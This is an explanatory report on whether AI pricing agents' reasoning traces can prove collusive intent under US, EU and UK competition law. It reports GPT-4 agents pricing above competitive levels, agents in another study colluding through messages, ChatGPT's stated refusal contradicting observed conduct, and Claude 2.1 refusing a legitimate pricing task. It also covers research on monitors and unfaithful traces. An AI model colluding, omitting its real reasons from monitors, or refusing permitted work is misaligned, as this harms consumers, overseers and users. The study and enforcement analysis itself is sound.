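# Reasoning Traces of AI Pricing Agents as Evidence of Collusive Intent in Antitrust Enforcement

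## Pricing agents, collusion and reasoning traces

A pricing agent is a language model that repeatedly sets a firm's prices with little or no human review. Hotels and airlines have used revenue-management software for decades, and *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of best-selling items on Amazon used software to set their prices. More recently, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, according to the 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024). Unlike older pricing software, a language model can write at length before it gives a price. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and parts of it read like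 a manager's private notes.

In one experiment by Fish and colleagues, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 planned in its notes to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", and the agents in that experiment kept their prices above the competitive level. If an auditor found such a sentence in a firm's logs, beside prices that stayed high for months, it would not by itself prove an agreement between firms. The sentence might accurately explain why the price stayed high, or it might be a stock phrase from business writing that had no effect on the price. Even if the explanation is accurate, a firm that keeps its price up because it expects its rival to match a cut has not necessarily agreed to anything with anyone.

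### The pricing game

Nearly all the experiments on this question use one game, repeated Bertrand competition, which Calvano and colleagues set up for an older kind of self-learning algorithm and Fish and colleagues adapted to language models. In each period, two firms (sometimes three) set their prices at the same time, and customers then respond. A run lasts 300 periods. In Fish and colleagues' version, each agent receives its unit cost, a ceiling above which no customer would buy, and the last 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It is not given the demand formula or told that its rival is a machine. Its instructions are to maximise long-run profit. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

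Per 100 units of market size, firm i sells

qᵢ = 100 · exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + 1]

and earns

πᵢ = (pᵢ − c) · qᵢ

where a = 2 is the quality of each product, c = 1 is the unit cost, and μ = 0.25 is the degree of differentiation between the products. A small μ means that customers switch for a small difference in price. The sum runs over all the firms, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing.

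A firm that takes its rival's price as given maximizes its profit when its margin, p − c, equals μ/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the market it serves. Both firms satisfy this condition at a price of 1.473, the Nash price, where neither gains by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge more, because a customer who switches from one product to the other still buys from the same owner. In the condition, s is then the combined share of the two products, and the resulting price is 1.925, the monopoly price.

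| Prices | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms at 1.473 | 47.1 each | 22.30 each |
| Both firms at 1.925 | 36.5 each | 33.75 each |
| One at 1.60, the other at 1.925 | 67.8 and 18.5 | 40.7 and 17.1 |

As the last row shows, when both firms charge 1.925, either can raise its profit from 33.75 to about 40.7 by cutting its price to 1.60. The most profitable cut is slightly smaller, to about 1.66. If both firms looked only one period ahead, the rival would respond to 1.66 by charging about 1.55, the first firm would then charge about 1.51, and prices would eventually settle at the Nash price of 1.473.

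The cut to 1.60 gains the firm 6.9 once, but every later period that the two firms spend at the Nash price costs it 11.45, compared with having left prices alone. Unless it discounts the next period's profit heavily, a firm that expects even one period of such retaliation does better not to cut. So among firms that understand their own interest, only the expectation of retaliation holds the price at 1.925. A sentence about price wars attracts attention because it describes this mechanism, which the theory requires. However, the theory does not predict that firms will end up at that price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that strategies that depend on past prices can support outcomes near the Nash price as well as outcomes near the monopoly price, and that the theory does not predict which one a given pair of agents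 will reach, so experiments are needed to find out.

Experimenters report the result as a profit gain, Δ:

Δ = (π − π at Nash) / (π at monopoly − π at Nash)

A Δ of 0 means Nash profit and a Δ of 1 means monopoly profit. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two agents built on a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek earned 27.36 each on average, so Δ = (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30) = 0.44.

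Because Δ measures profit, a low Δ does not prove that prices are low. When the same experimenters posed the task as a bare symbolic math problem, the average price rose to 2.829, far above the monopoly price, while Δ fell to −1.313, meaning the firms earned less than they would have in competition. The benchmarks also change with the number of firms. With three firms, *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) puts the Nash price at about 1.37 and the monopoly price at about 2.00.

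The game is stylised, and not every experimenter relies on it. Bichler and colleagues also use a version with identical goods, in which the cheaper firm takes every customer and the Nash price is at or just above cost. This is a harsher test, since most of the standard learning algorithms they tried ended up pricing near cost. A more serious limit is that outside the laboratory, nobody knows the demand formula exactly, so an auditor can't compute a firm's Δ directly. Reasoning traces appeal partly because they seem to offer a way round this problem.

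### Tacit and explicit collusion

Calvano and colleagues take their definition of collusion from Harrington (2018), *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*: a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price above the competitive level. Economists do not treat a high price as proof of collusion, because without such a scheme it may be a mistake. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which an algorithm keeps a running score for each action it can take. In that study, algorithms with no memory of past actions restricted output even more than algorithms with memory did. The algorithms without memory could not have punished anybody, and had probably failed to learn the game. In their own experiments, Calvano and colleagues looked for punishment and found it: after one algorithm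 cut its price, the other retaliated for a limited time, and both prices then gradually rose again.

Writers on language models use "collusion" more loosely. Fish and colleagues define it broadly to include any supracompetitive outcome (one above the Nash level) that learning algorithms produce without human design, although they also look for signs of reward and punishment in the prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes further and treats collusion as the only way to earn supracompetitive profit, which the Q-learning example gives reason to doubt. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal connotations. A Δ of 0.44 therefore counts as collusion under the broad definition and as a reason to investigate under the narrow one.

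Tacit collusion is supracompetitive pricing that firms sustain by anticipating each other's reactions, without communication or agreement. In explicit collusion, the firms communicate and agree on what to charge. The incentive to cheat is the same in both cases, since a cartel member charging 1.925 would also gain 6.9 by cutting its price to 1.60. Communication helps firms coordinate. Without it, they must settle on one of the many prices between 1.473 and 1.925, decide who raises first, and recognise a punishment when they see it. Economists have generally thought this very hard for human managers to do without communicating. The law attaches most of its consequences to agreement, so the economic distinction between tacit and explicit collusion is close to the legal one, but not identical.

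A cartel member, a firm that merely watches its rival, and a firm in full competition might all write a sentence about avoiding a price war. At the competitive price of 1.473, a further cut would reduce the firm's profit even if its rival did not respond, so a note warning against cutting is ordinary prudence. The sentence's value as evidence therefore depends in large part on the price that accompanies it.

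### What an agent leaves in writing

"The agent's reasoning" can refer to several texts that do not deserve equal weight. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the prompt contains a form in which the model enters its "observations and thoughts", then new contents for two files named PLANS.txt and INSIGHTS.txt, and finally a price. The observations are an explanation that the 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote because the form had a space for it.

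More recent reasoning models do not need such a form. Their developers have trained them to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and models in the DeepSeek-R1 family output this raw reasoning. Many commercial vendors release only a summary of it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. These changes could decide a pricing case. An agent might consider retaliation among ten factors, reject it, return to it and finally set the price on other grounds, while a two-line summary might state only that the agent held the price to avoid a price war.

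The agent writes the plans file in one period and reads it in the next, because the model keeps no other memory between periods. A line in the file becomes part of the input to the next decision and can persist for as long as the agent keeps copying it forward, so the plans file is the closest of all the texts to a standing policy. An explanation that the software discards can affect only the price that immediately follows it.

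Agents also write for an audience. A firm may ask its agent to justify a price to a manager, a customer or a regulator, and Li and colleagues note that such explanations may sacrifice accuracy for clarity, compliance with policy or persuasion. For example, when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion with other sellers, it said it would not, because such coordination is illegal and unethical. Yet in their experiments, agents built on a GPT-4 model had already priced well above the Nash level. Human justifications in emails, meetings and text messages, by contrast, are a classic source of evidence of conspiracy, because people address them to colleagues who will act on them.

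Messages to other agents are a different kind of evidence from reasoning traces. Fish and colleagues let their agents interact only through prices, but they point to an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, in which agents had other channels and used them to collude. A message that proposes a common price moves the case from tacit towards explicit collusion. It matters whether or not it reveals the sender's true reasons, because offering to fix prices is itself an act.

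### Faithfulness and monitorability

The difficulty with the remaining texts is working out how the words relate to the price. Researchers describe this relation with two terms that are easy to confuse.

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the output. Li and colleagues require that the model's internal activations encode what a sentence of the trace states, and that this encoding contribute causally to the answer. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's activations, so researchers often test behaviour instead. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer and reasoning on one input and guesses its answer on a similar input. The faithfulness score is how much the reasoning improves the guess. In a pricing case, the predictor would read a trace from a period in which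 the rival charged 1.90 and guess what the agent would have charged if the rival had cut its price to 1.60.

Monitorability is "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", a definition by Guan and colleagues that Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. The monitor reading the trace may be a person or another model, and a trace that an expert can use may be useless to a weaker reader. Monitorability depends as much on the property being predicted as on the monitor. The property might be an outcome, such as whether the price is supracompetitive, or a process, such as whether the agent worked out how its rival would respond. The property closest to intent is influence, such as whether expected retaliation kept the price up.

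Even a faithful trace can be of little use to a monitor. Lee and Park compared the causes given in nine models' traces with the statistical dependencies in the prices those models set. In the two-firm game, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the closest match, scoring 0.937 out of 1, and its Δ was 0.56. A trace that accurately shows that the agent watches its rival's price could come from a colluding firm or a fierce competitor.

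Li and colleagues found something similar outside pricing, when a DeepSeek model analysed computer code for security flaws. Removing an internal signal tied to one step of the stated reasoning changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This is modest evidence, of borderline statistical significance, that the reasoning step influenced the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses with access to the code, the trace and the correct answer. Its grades were right 42 per cent of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53 per cent of the time.

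A monitor's success also does not show that reasoning traces are faithful. In a second study, Li and colleagues added false expert endorsements to exam questions, and a monitor separated the answers that had changed from those that had not in all 22 test cases. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the model failed, so the study left open whether the traces were faithful. Similarly, a hypothetical pricing agent might add the words "avoid a price war" whenever its price exceeds 1.80, regardless of what produced that price. A monitor could use the phrase to identify every high price, but the phrase would not explain any of them. An auditor screening thousands of agents could still use it to choose which ones to test, but a court could not use it to determine why the price stayed high.

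*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also distinguishes both properties from simple consistency between the trace and the output. If an agent writes that it will cut its price to 1.60 and then charges 1.90, a reader can see the inconsistency at once. Omission is much harder to spot. On a difficult medical-diagnosis task, Bürger and colleagues compared how often a model reached the right diagnosis with and without the patient's sex in the case notes. For cases the model could not solve without writing out its reasoning, they calculated that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers. The traces almost never mentioned it. A pricing agent could likewise keep its price high because it expects retaliation, without ever mentioning price wars in its trace.

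## What competition law must prove and what a trace could show

### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read the three nouns together as requiring an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed the phrases that courts use for this requirement, among them "unity of purpose", "meeting of minds" and "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns it without studying its effects on the market. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

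Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between undertakings (firms), decisions by their associations, and concerted practices that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement requires a "concurrence of wills". A concerted practice requires less. Firms can engage in one by knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they have not settled any terms. They must still have some direct or indirect contact, and a pricing agent that only watches its rival's prices has none.

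Neither law prohibits high prices, or even collusion in the economist's sense. Harrington, in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains that communication produces collusion, which in turn produces supracompetitive prices. The prices hurt customers, but American law targets the communication that led to them. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court called conscious parallelism "not in itself unlawful", describing it as the process by which firms in a concentrated market "might in effect share monopoly power" by recognising their common interests. Judge Richard Posner, in a case about the price of text messages, wrote that a firm may raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise" and "fearing the consequences if they do not", provided it has not communicated with them about it. An agent that holds its price for fear of a price war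 is doing roughly what Posner described.

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable but that courts have almost no workable remedy for it, since they cannot sensibly order a firm to price "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Harrington adds that collusion is hard to prove, because two petrol stations that raise their prices together may have faced the same rise in the wholesale price, or one may have invited the other to collude, and the difference lies in what the managers were thinking. Gal (2023), in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*, reports a further reason, the traditional assumption that firms rarely manage to coordinate without an agreement. Pricing software has weakened that assumption. Gal cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found no effect on prices when one of two local rivals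 adopted algorithmic pricing but a substantial increase when both did.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint that describes only parallel conduct fails. It must contain enough facts to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents before trial, will turn up evidence of an agreement. To win later, the plaintiff needs evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the firms acted independently, a test from *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984). The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position in *Wood Pulp II* (1993), holding that parallel prices prove concertation only if nothing else plausibly explains them. A producer may set its prices with "the present or foreseeable conduct of his competitors" in mind, according to a 2017 EU submission to the OECD quoted in Chen's *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (2026).

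### Plus factors

Cartels rarely leave a signed agreement, so American courts let plaintiffs prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence. Plaintiffs must show parallel conduct and also "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. The Third Circuit recognises at least three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest (meaning it would be irrational in a competitive market), and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as proof that the firms exchanged assurances.

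In a market with few sellers, motive and conduct against interest do little to prove an agreement. Every seller has a motive to keep prices high, and, as in the pricing game, a seller that expects retaliation serves its own interest by not cutting them. Such cases therefore depend mostly on evidence of a traditional conspiracy, and a trace that records only the agent's view of its rival does not provide it.

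Some design choices can also count as plus factors. Gal's examples are a firm making its algorithm or data easy for competitors to observe, and a firm locking its algorithm so it is hard to change, which commits the firm to the prices the algorithm produces. Both acts are deliberate and avoidable, and a firm seldom needs them for a legitimate purpose. By the same reasoning, publishing a pricing agent's prompt or plans file where rivals could read it would deserve investigation, even if the contents were innocuous.

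The *Cornish-Adebiyi* case shows how talk of price wars can become evidence of agreement. Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that the hotels fixed room rates through Rainmaker, Cendyn's pricing software. According to the complaint, each hotel gave the software its current, non-public rates and occupancy, and the software used all the hotels' data to recommend a rate to each. The hotels allegedly accepted the recommendations 90 per cent of the time. Between 2017 and 2019 their combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. A trial judge dismissed the case for lack of a "rim", the agreement that connects competitors to one another in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The hub is a vendor that deals separately with each competitor.

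On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had before let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. Less than a year earlier, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar complaint about Las Vegas hotels. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in April 2026.

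Part of the complaint reads like the notes of a pricing agent in an experiment. A former Cendyn vice-president encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the company allegedly led discussions with hotel executives about raising revenue "while avoiding price wars". The Third Circuit judges counted both allegations in favour of an agreement. But Cendyn was addressing competitors who all used its software and, according to the plaintiffs, knew that the others did too. Competitors do not see an agent's private note about price wars, so it gives them no assurance.

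The judges also considered how casino-hotels make money. An extra guest brings gambling revenue as well as the price of the room, so keeping rates high while rooms stood empty was unusually costly. The judges could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' confidence that nobody would undercut them. They were deciding only whether the case could proceed, however, so they took the allegations as true.

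### What a faithful trace would prove

Suppose an investigator has a complete and entirely faithful trace, which shows that the agent set a price of 1.90 because it expected its rival to match any cut. The investigator has then proved that the firm anticipated its rival's response, which is lawful. The trace may even help the defence, especially if the court trusts it. Under *Monsanto*, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and a faithful trace that leads from public price history to a price, without any contact with the rival, is a record of independent action.

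Gal reaches the same conclusion by considering how a firm might design its algorithm. Even if the firm programmed it never to breach antitrust law, the algorithm could still coordinate with its rivals, because coordination without agreement does not breach that law. So an agent could correctly write that its high price complies with the law.

One reply is that the law tolerates tacit collusion partly because nobody can see a manager's strategy, and that this reason no longer applies when the strategy can be read. This is a fair argument for changing the law, but until then courts must still require proof of an agreement. It also does not solve the problem Breyer raised about remedies.

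A plan to punish the rival is more revealing than a fear of price wars. An agent might write, "If Firm B goes below 1.80, charge 1.50 for three periods, then return to 1.90." This is a scheme of rewards and punishments, so it meets Harrington's definition of collusion, and a firm that only wanted more sales would have no reason to decide in advance when its low price should end. Legally, though, it is still one firm's plan. If the rival's agent had written the same threshold and the same three periods, an investigator should ask why they match. Either a secret exchange or two copies of one model reading the same price history would explain it.

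The law on signalling is less settled. An agent might raise its price for a few periods to show its rival that it is willing to charge more. In his text-message opinion, Posner treated a unilateral increase as lawful, but in an earlier case about corn syrup he observed that such an increase can be seen as an offer, which competitors accept by raising their own prices. In Harrington's view, agents would violate the Sherman Act if they coordinated through arbitrary messages unrelated to competition, but not if they coordinated through their prices. A trace could be decisive in distinguishing the two. If an agent charges 1.937 for one period, the price data alone cannot show whether the last digits mean anything. A faithful trace in which the agent assigns them a meaning would show that it was using the price to send a message.

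A trace may refer to an understanding with a competitor, such as "Firm B and I have agreed to stay above 1.80". The weight of this statement as evidence depends on whether anything outside the trace corresponds to it, even though it looks like the most damaging thing an agent could write. A language model may use "agreed" to describe a pattern it noticed in the price history, or it may invent an agreement altogether. The statement is most useful as a lead for investigators, who can then look for messages, a shared vendor or a common source of data.

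It also matters why an agent expects its rival not to undercut it. The agent may expect this because Firm B has matched every price for 50 periods, which is ordinary interdependence. But if the agent writes that Firm B gets its prices from the same service and that the service has both firms' bookings, the trace points to an exchange of confidential information. The Third Circuit said such exchanges can support an inference of price-fixing, and cited scholars who class them as a "super plus factor".

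Finally, an agent might recognise that its conduct could be illegal and continue. This seems to be direct evidence of a guilty mind, which matters most in criminal cases, although prosecutors need not prove that the defendant knew its conduct was a crime. They must prove intent. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence and that a jury may not presume it from an effect on prices. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech on 14 May 2026, Daniel Glad, head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, described the Sherman Act as a general-intent crime, which means prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to do what it did.

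The prosecution therefore does not need an agent's admission that its conduct is illegal, and the admission cannot make up for the lack of an agreement. Lawful price-matching remains lawful even if the agent believes it is a crime. The admission would mainly affect any human who read it, because that person could no longer plead ignorance.

### Whose intent counts

In Harrington's central example, two managers independently install learning software to raise profits. Neither knows about the other's purchase or understands how the software works, and within months the programs are colluding. Harrington argues that the firms have not broken the law, because the managers never had a meeting of minds and did not foresee the result. He quotes a 2017 US Justice Department statement that firms which independently adopt the same or similar algorithms are unlikely to face antitrust liability, even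 if interdependent pricing becomes more likely.

The remaining possibility is to treat the agent's own text as the firm's state of mind. American companies are already liable for antitrust violations by their employees, even when the employees acted against express instructions, and a pricing agent does the work of an employee. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), proposed replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to do something, the algorithm probably isn't either. The Third Circuit quoted her with approval. Chen reports that some scholars go further, including Asil and Wollmann, who argued in 2023 that large language models can have the criminal intent to collude.

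Harrington cited John Searle's Chinese Room argument against this. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside the room take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand his own answers. By this reasoning, a program that coordinates prices does not understand that it is restraining competition. Even if programs could understand, they would need mutual understanding, in which each keeps its price high because it grasps that the other is doing so on the same basis. Harrington doubted that any court would accept that two programs had such an understanding.

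Harrington was writing about software that learns by trial and error and produces no prose. A language model can easily write a sentence about what it expects its rival to do, so lawyers can now cite text, whereas Harrington had only code. This doesn't affect Searle's argument, since he already assumed that the answers would be fluent. Chen objects to the human comparison on different grounds. She argues that the behaviour of pricing systems comes from their restricted strategies, their input data and the incentives of the platforms that supply them, and that regulators should address these directly.

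Even if a court attributed every word of a trace to the firm, it would have established only that firm's intention, and an agreement requires at least two parties. A firm is also allowed to watch its rivals' prices.

Glad said that in the Justice Department's view, "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system" and depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. He thereby avoided the question of whether machines have minds. Under this approach, it matters whether anyone at the firm read the traces.

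Suppose that a pricing manager reads the agent's traces every week, sees that it holds its price at 1.90 because it expects its rival to match any cut, and leaves it running. The manager has adopted the agent's strategy, which is lawful. If the rival firm's manager does the same, and each guesses that the other has, the firms are still in the situation Posner describes, counting on each other without communicating. The outcome changes if the trace records an exchange with the rival's agent about a common price. A manager who reads that and leaves the agent running has, in Glad's terms, knowingly used a system to do what the firm could not lawfully do directly, and the log may show when the manager found out.

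If a firm becomes liable by learning from a trace what its agent is doing, it has a reason not to read the trace. Glad warned companies against this, saying that "the model did it" is not a form of compliance and that a firm that merely follows its model has no meaningful controls. But he did not claim that failing to read a trace is itself an offence, and a prosecutor would need other proof that the firm knew what its agent was doing.

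Developers are further from the pricing decision, though one developer may serve all the competitors in a market. Harrington quotes lawyers who argue that software is always the product of its programmers, who could have programmed it to comply with the Sherman Act. He answers that compliance means not communicating, so agents that coordinate only through prices already comply. The developer faces more legal risk if the model carries confidential information between customers. Glad observed that, according to their published terms, most AI providers train on user inputs by default, so competitors who knowingly put private data into the same model could turn it into a hub. He also named engineers, data scientists and product managers among those who might be witnesses in an algorithmic case, or face personal liability if their conduct was unlawful.

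### Current enforcement positions

The Justice Department's position still depends on agreement. Glad called the rim "the hinge" of these cases, whether the hub is a spreadsheet or a large language model. He gave the example of two competitors that feed non-public data into the same pricing model and follow its recommendations. If each understood that its data would shape what the other received, he said, the antitrust analysis starts with that understanding and, on the right record, can end with it. He added that he was not previewing a charging theory. Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* infers that the department is not concerned with a model that uses only one competitor's data to recommend a price. If so, its concern would not extend to most of the agents in the pricing experiments, which see their own sales and their rivals' public prices.

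The civil cases follow the same pattern. O'Brien's *Collusion By Code* (2026) traces it to November 2023, when the Justice Department argued that competitors commit per se price-fixing if they knowingly pool sensitive data in an algorithm they rely on, even if it only recommends prices. The department repeated the argument under the next administration. In November 2025 it settled with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The settlement limits the company to rental data at least 12 months old and bars it from reporting rents for areas smaller than a state, but does not ban algorithmic pricing.

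When Glad spoke in May, he could still cite the trial court's dismissal of *Cornish-Adebiyi* as a sign of how courts were treating these cases. The Third Circuit reversed that dismissal in July, making the American case law less uniform. A review by law firm Paul Weiss, summarised in PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* in November 2026, found that courts were generally more receptive to claims about pooled confidential data and specific price recommendations than to claims about public information or a company's own data.

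California changed its antitrust law with Assembly Bill 325, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 6 October 2025 and which took effect in 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a "common pricing algorithm" is any methodology used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price. This definition could cover a commercial language model that many firms use and that reads rivals' public prices. But the ban is narrower. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2025) prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and a second provision prohibits coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) cites these limits as a reason to doubt that the law reaches much conduct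 that was previously legal.

The bill's pleading rule may matter more for reasoning traces. Under the rule, as quoted in a California Energy Commission notice (2026), a complaint must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". Plaintiffs who cannot yet see inside a defendant's pricing system should therefore find it easier to reach the stage at which they can ask for its logs, though they must still eventually prove a conspiracy.

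Brambilla's *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2025) identifies a gap in Article 101 of EU competition law where self-learning systems coordinate prices without human input or explicit agreement. The United Kingdom's equivalent rule, the Chapter I prohibition, has the same limit. In *AI and collusion*, published on 4 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains that Chapter I applies only to agreements or concerted practices, but that a market investigation may allow it to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. In such an investigation, a trace about price wars could help explain why prices are high without the CMA having to prove that anybody broke the law. The CMA also advises firms that price with language models to stress-test their prompts and consider adding explicit instructions against collusion.

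### Liability without agreement

The closest American counterpart is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreement. The FTC has used it mainly against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. Harrington suggests Section 5 could also apply to collusive pricing algorithms. He relies on enforcement principles that the agency withdrew in 2021 and replaced with a broader statement in 2022, but the wording of the statute has not changed.

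*du Pont v. FTC* (1984) limits this route but also gives traces their clearest legal use. The FTC had invoked Section 5 against makers of petrol additives, arguing that their separate practices helped keep prices high. The Second Circuit set the order aside. As Gal notes, the judges held that consciously parallel pricing in an oligopoly does not by itself violate the antitrust laws. Without an agreement, they wanted evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or of the absence of an independent, legitimate business reason. A trace can bear directly on both. A faithful trace showing that an agent adopted a practice solely so that its rival could detect and punish price cuts would give the FTC evidence of purpose that it lacked against du Pont. A trace showing only an aim of avoiding a price war would probably not be enough, since that is a legitimate business reason for leaving a price alone.

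Harrington's main proposal goes further and would make certain pricing rules illegal in themselves. A pricing rule is the part of an algorithm that converts a situation, such as last period's prices, into a price. In his example, two firms can each charge a high or a low price. One collusive rule is to charge the high price if both firms charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. If one firm undercuts the other, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. In this simple market, Harrington would prohibit any rule that depends on the rival's past price. Firms could still charge the high price as often as they liked, but not as a reward for how the rival had priced.

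Real firms have good reasons to look at their rivals' prices, so he does not propose that definition for real markets. He would instead choose the prohibited set with the help of a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(the rule is in the prohibited set | it is collusive) / Pr(the rule is in the prohibited set | it is competitive)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a definition catches 80 per cent of collusive rules and 10 per cent of competitive ones, so the ratio between the two rates is 8. If 50 of 1,000 pricing agents use collusive rules, the definition catches 40 of them and 95 of the 950 competitive agents, so about 30 per cent of those caught are collusive. The same arithmetic applies to a sentence in a trace. If 60 per cent of colluding agents and 50 per cent of competing agents write about avoiding price wars, the ratio is only 1.2. An agent that writes such a sentence then has about a 6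 per cent chance of being collusive, compared with 5 per cent for an agent picked at random.

To decide which properties of pricing algorithms to prohibit, Harrington proposes running learning algorithms in simulated markets, identifying the properties that appear when prices are above the competitive level but not when they are competitive, and then rerunning the simulations with those properties prohibited. Investigators would enforce the ban by reading an algorithm's code or by feeding it chosen inputs and observing its prices. He argues that this answers Breyer's objection because a court could order a firm to stop using a rule with a particular property without ordering it to ignore its competitors, and the firm could test its own algorithm to check whether it complied.

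Harrington concedes that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, and that an algorithm that keeps learning may no longer use the rule that first raised suspicion. His proposal also depends on his preliminary judgement that the properties that support collusion are distinct from those that make pricing efficient. If they overlap, the likelihood ratio will be low for every definition, and the ban will either catch almost nobody or deter useful software. Abbott (2025), in *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements*, already sees a risk that existing cases will discourage firms from using algorithms and so harm both producers and consumers.

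Others think a ban on collusive rules would cover too little. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets without collusion. For example, if one firm can reprice every day and its rival only once a week, the slower firm learns that the faster one will always respond to its price cuts, and stops trying to be cheapest. Neither firm need be punishing the other, so a test for punishment could clear them both while customers continued to pay more.

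Harrington's 2018 case for the ban rests on the claim that an algorithm's strategy is "in principle, observable", because the rule is written in its code. He accepted that reading the code would reveal little about deep-learning systems, and the same is true of a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters and on the wording of its prompt. The reasoning trace is the closest thing it has to a readable rule. To enforce the ban by reading traces, an authority would have to show that the trace describes how the agent actually sets its prices. Otherwise, it would have to test the prices themselves.

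## What pricing agents write and whether it moves their prices

Fish and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an agent's writing affects its prices. They changed the notes of GPT-4 agents partway through a run and compared the resulting prices with the original ones. Their result is easier to interpret if we know what the agents charged and wrote without interference.

### Prices under two prompts

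Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 after testing five language models in a market with a single seller. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs, and none of the other models found it once. Two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended early because the model kept refusing the task. In one refusal, it declined to give advice "that could potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". The market had no competitor, so suspicious wording can appear where collusion is impossible.

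The main experiment had two competing firms and two prompts. Both prompts make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1, the profit prompt, then repeats that the agent should not undermine profitability. P2, the sales prompt, suggests "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and adds that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. In December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues did 21 runs of 300 periods each for each prompt, with both firms using the same prompt.

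Agents with either prompt priced above the Nash level. With the sales prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.689 and the average profit was 28.62, which gives Δ = 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The prompts differed in what they emphasised. Only the sales prompt states that undercutting a competitor typically sells more, but when Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether it does, agents with each prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

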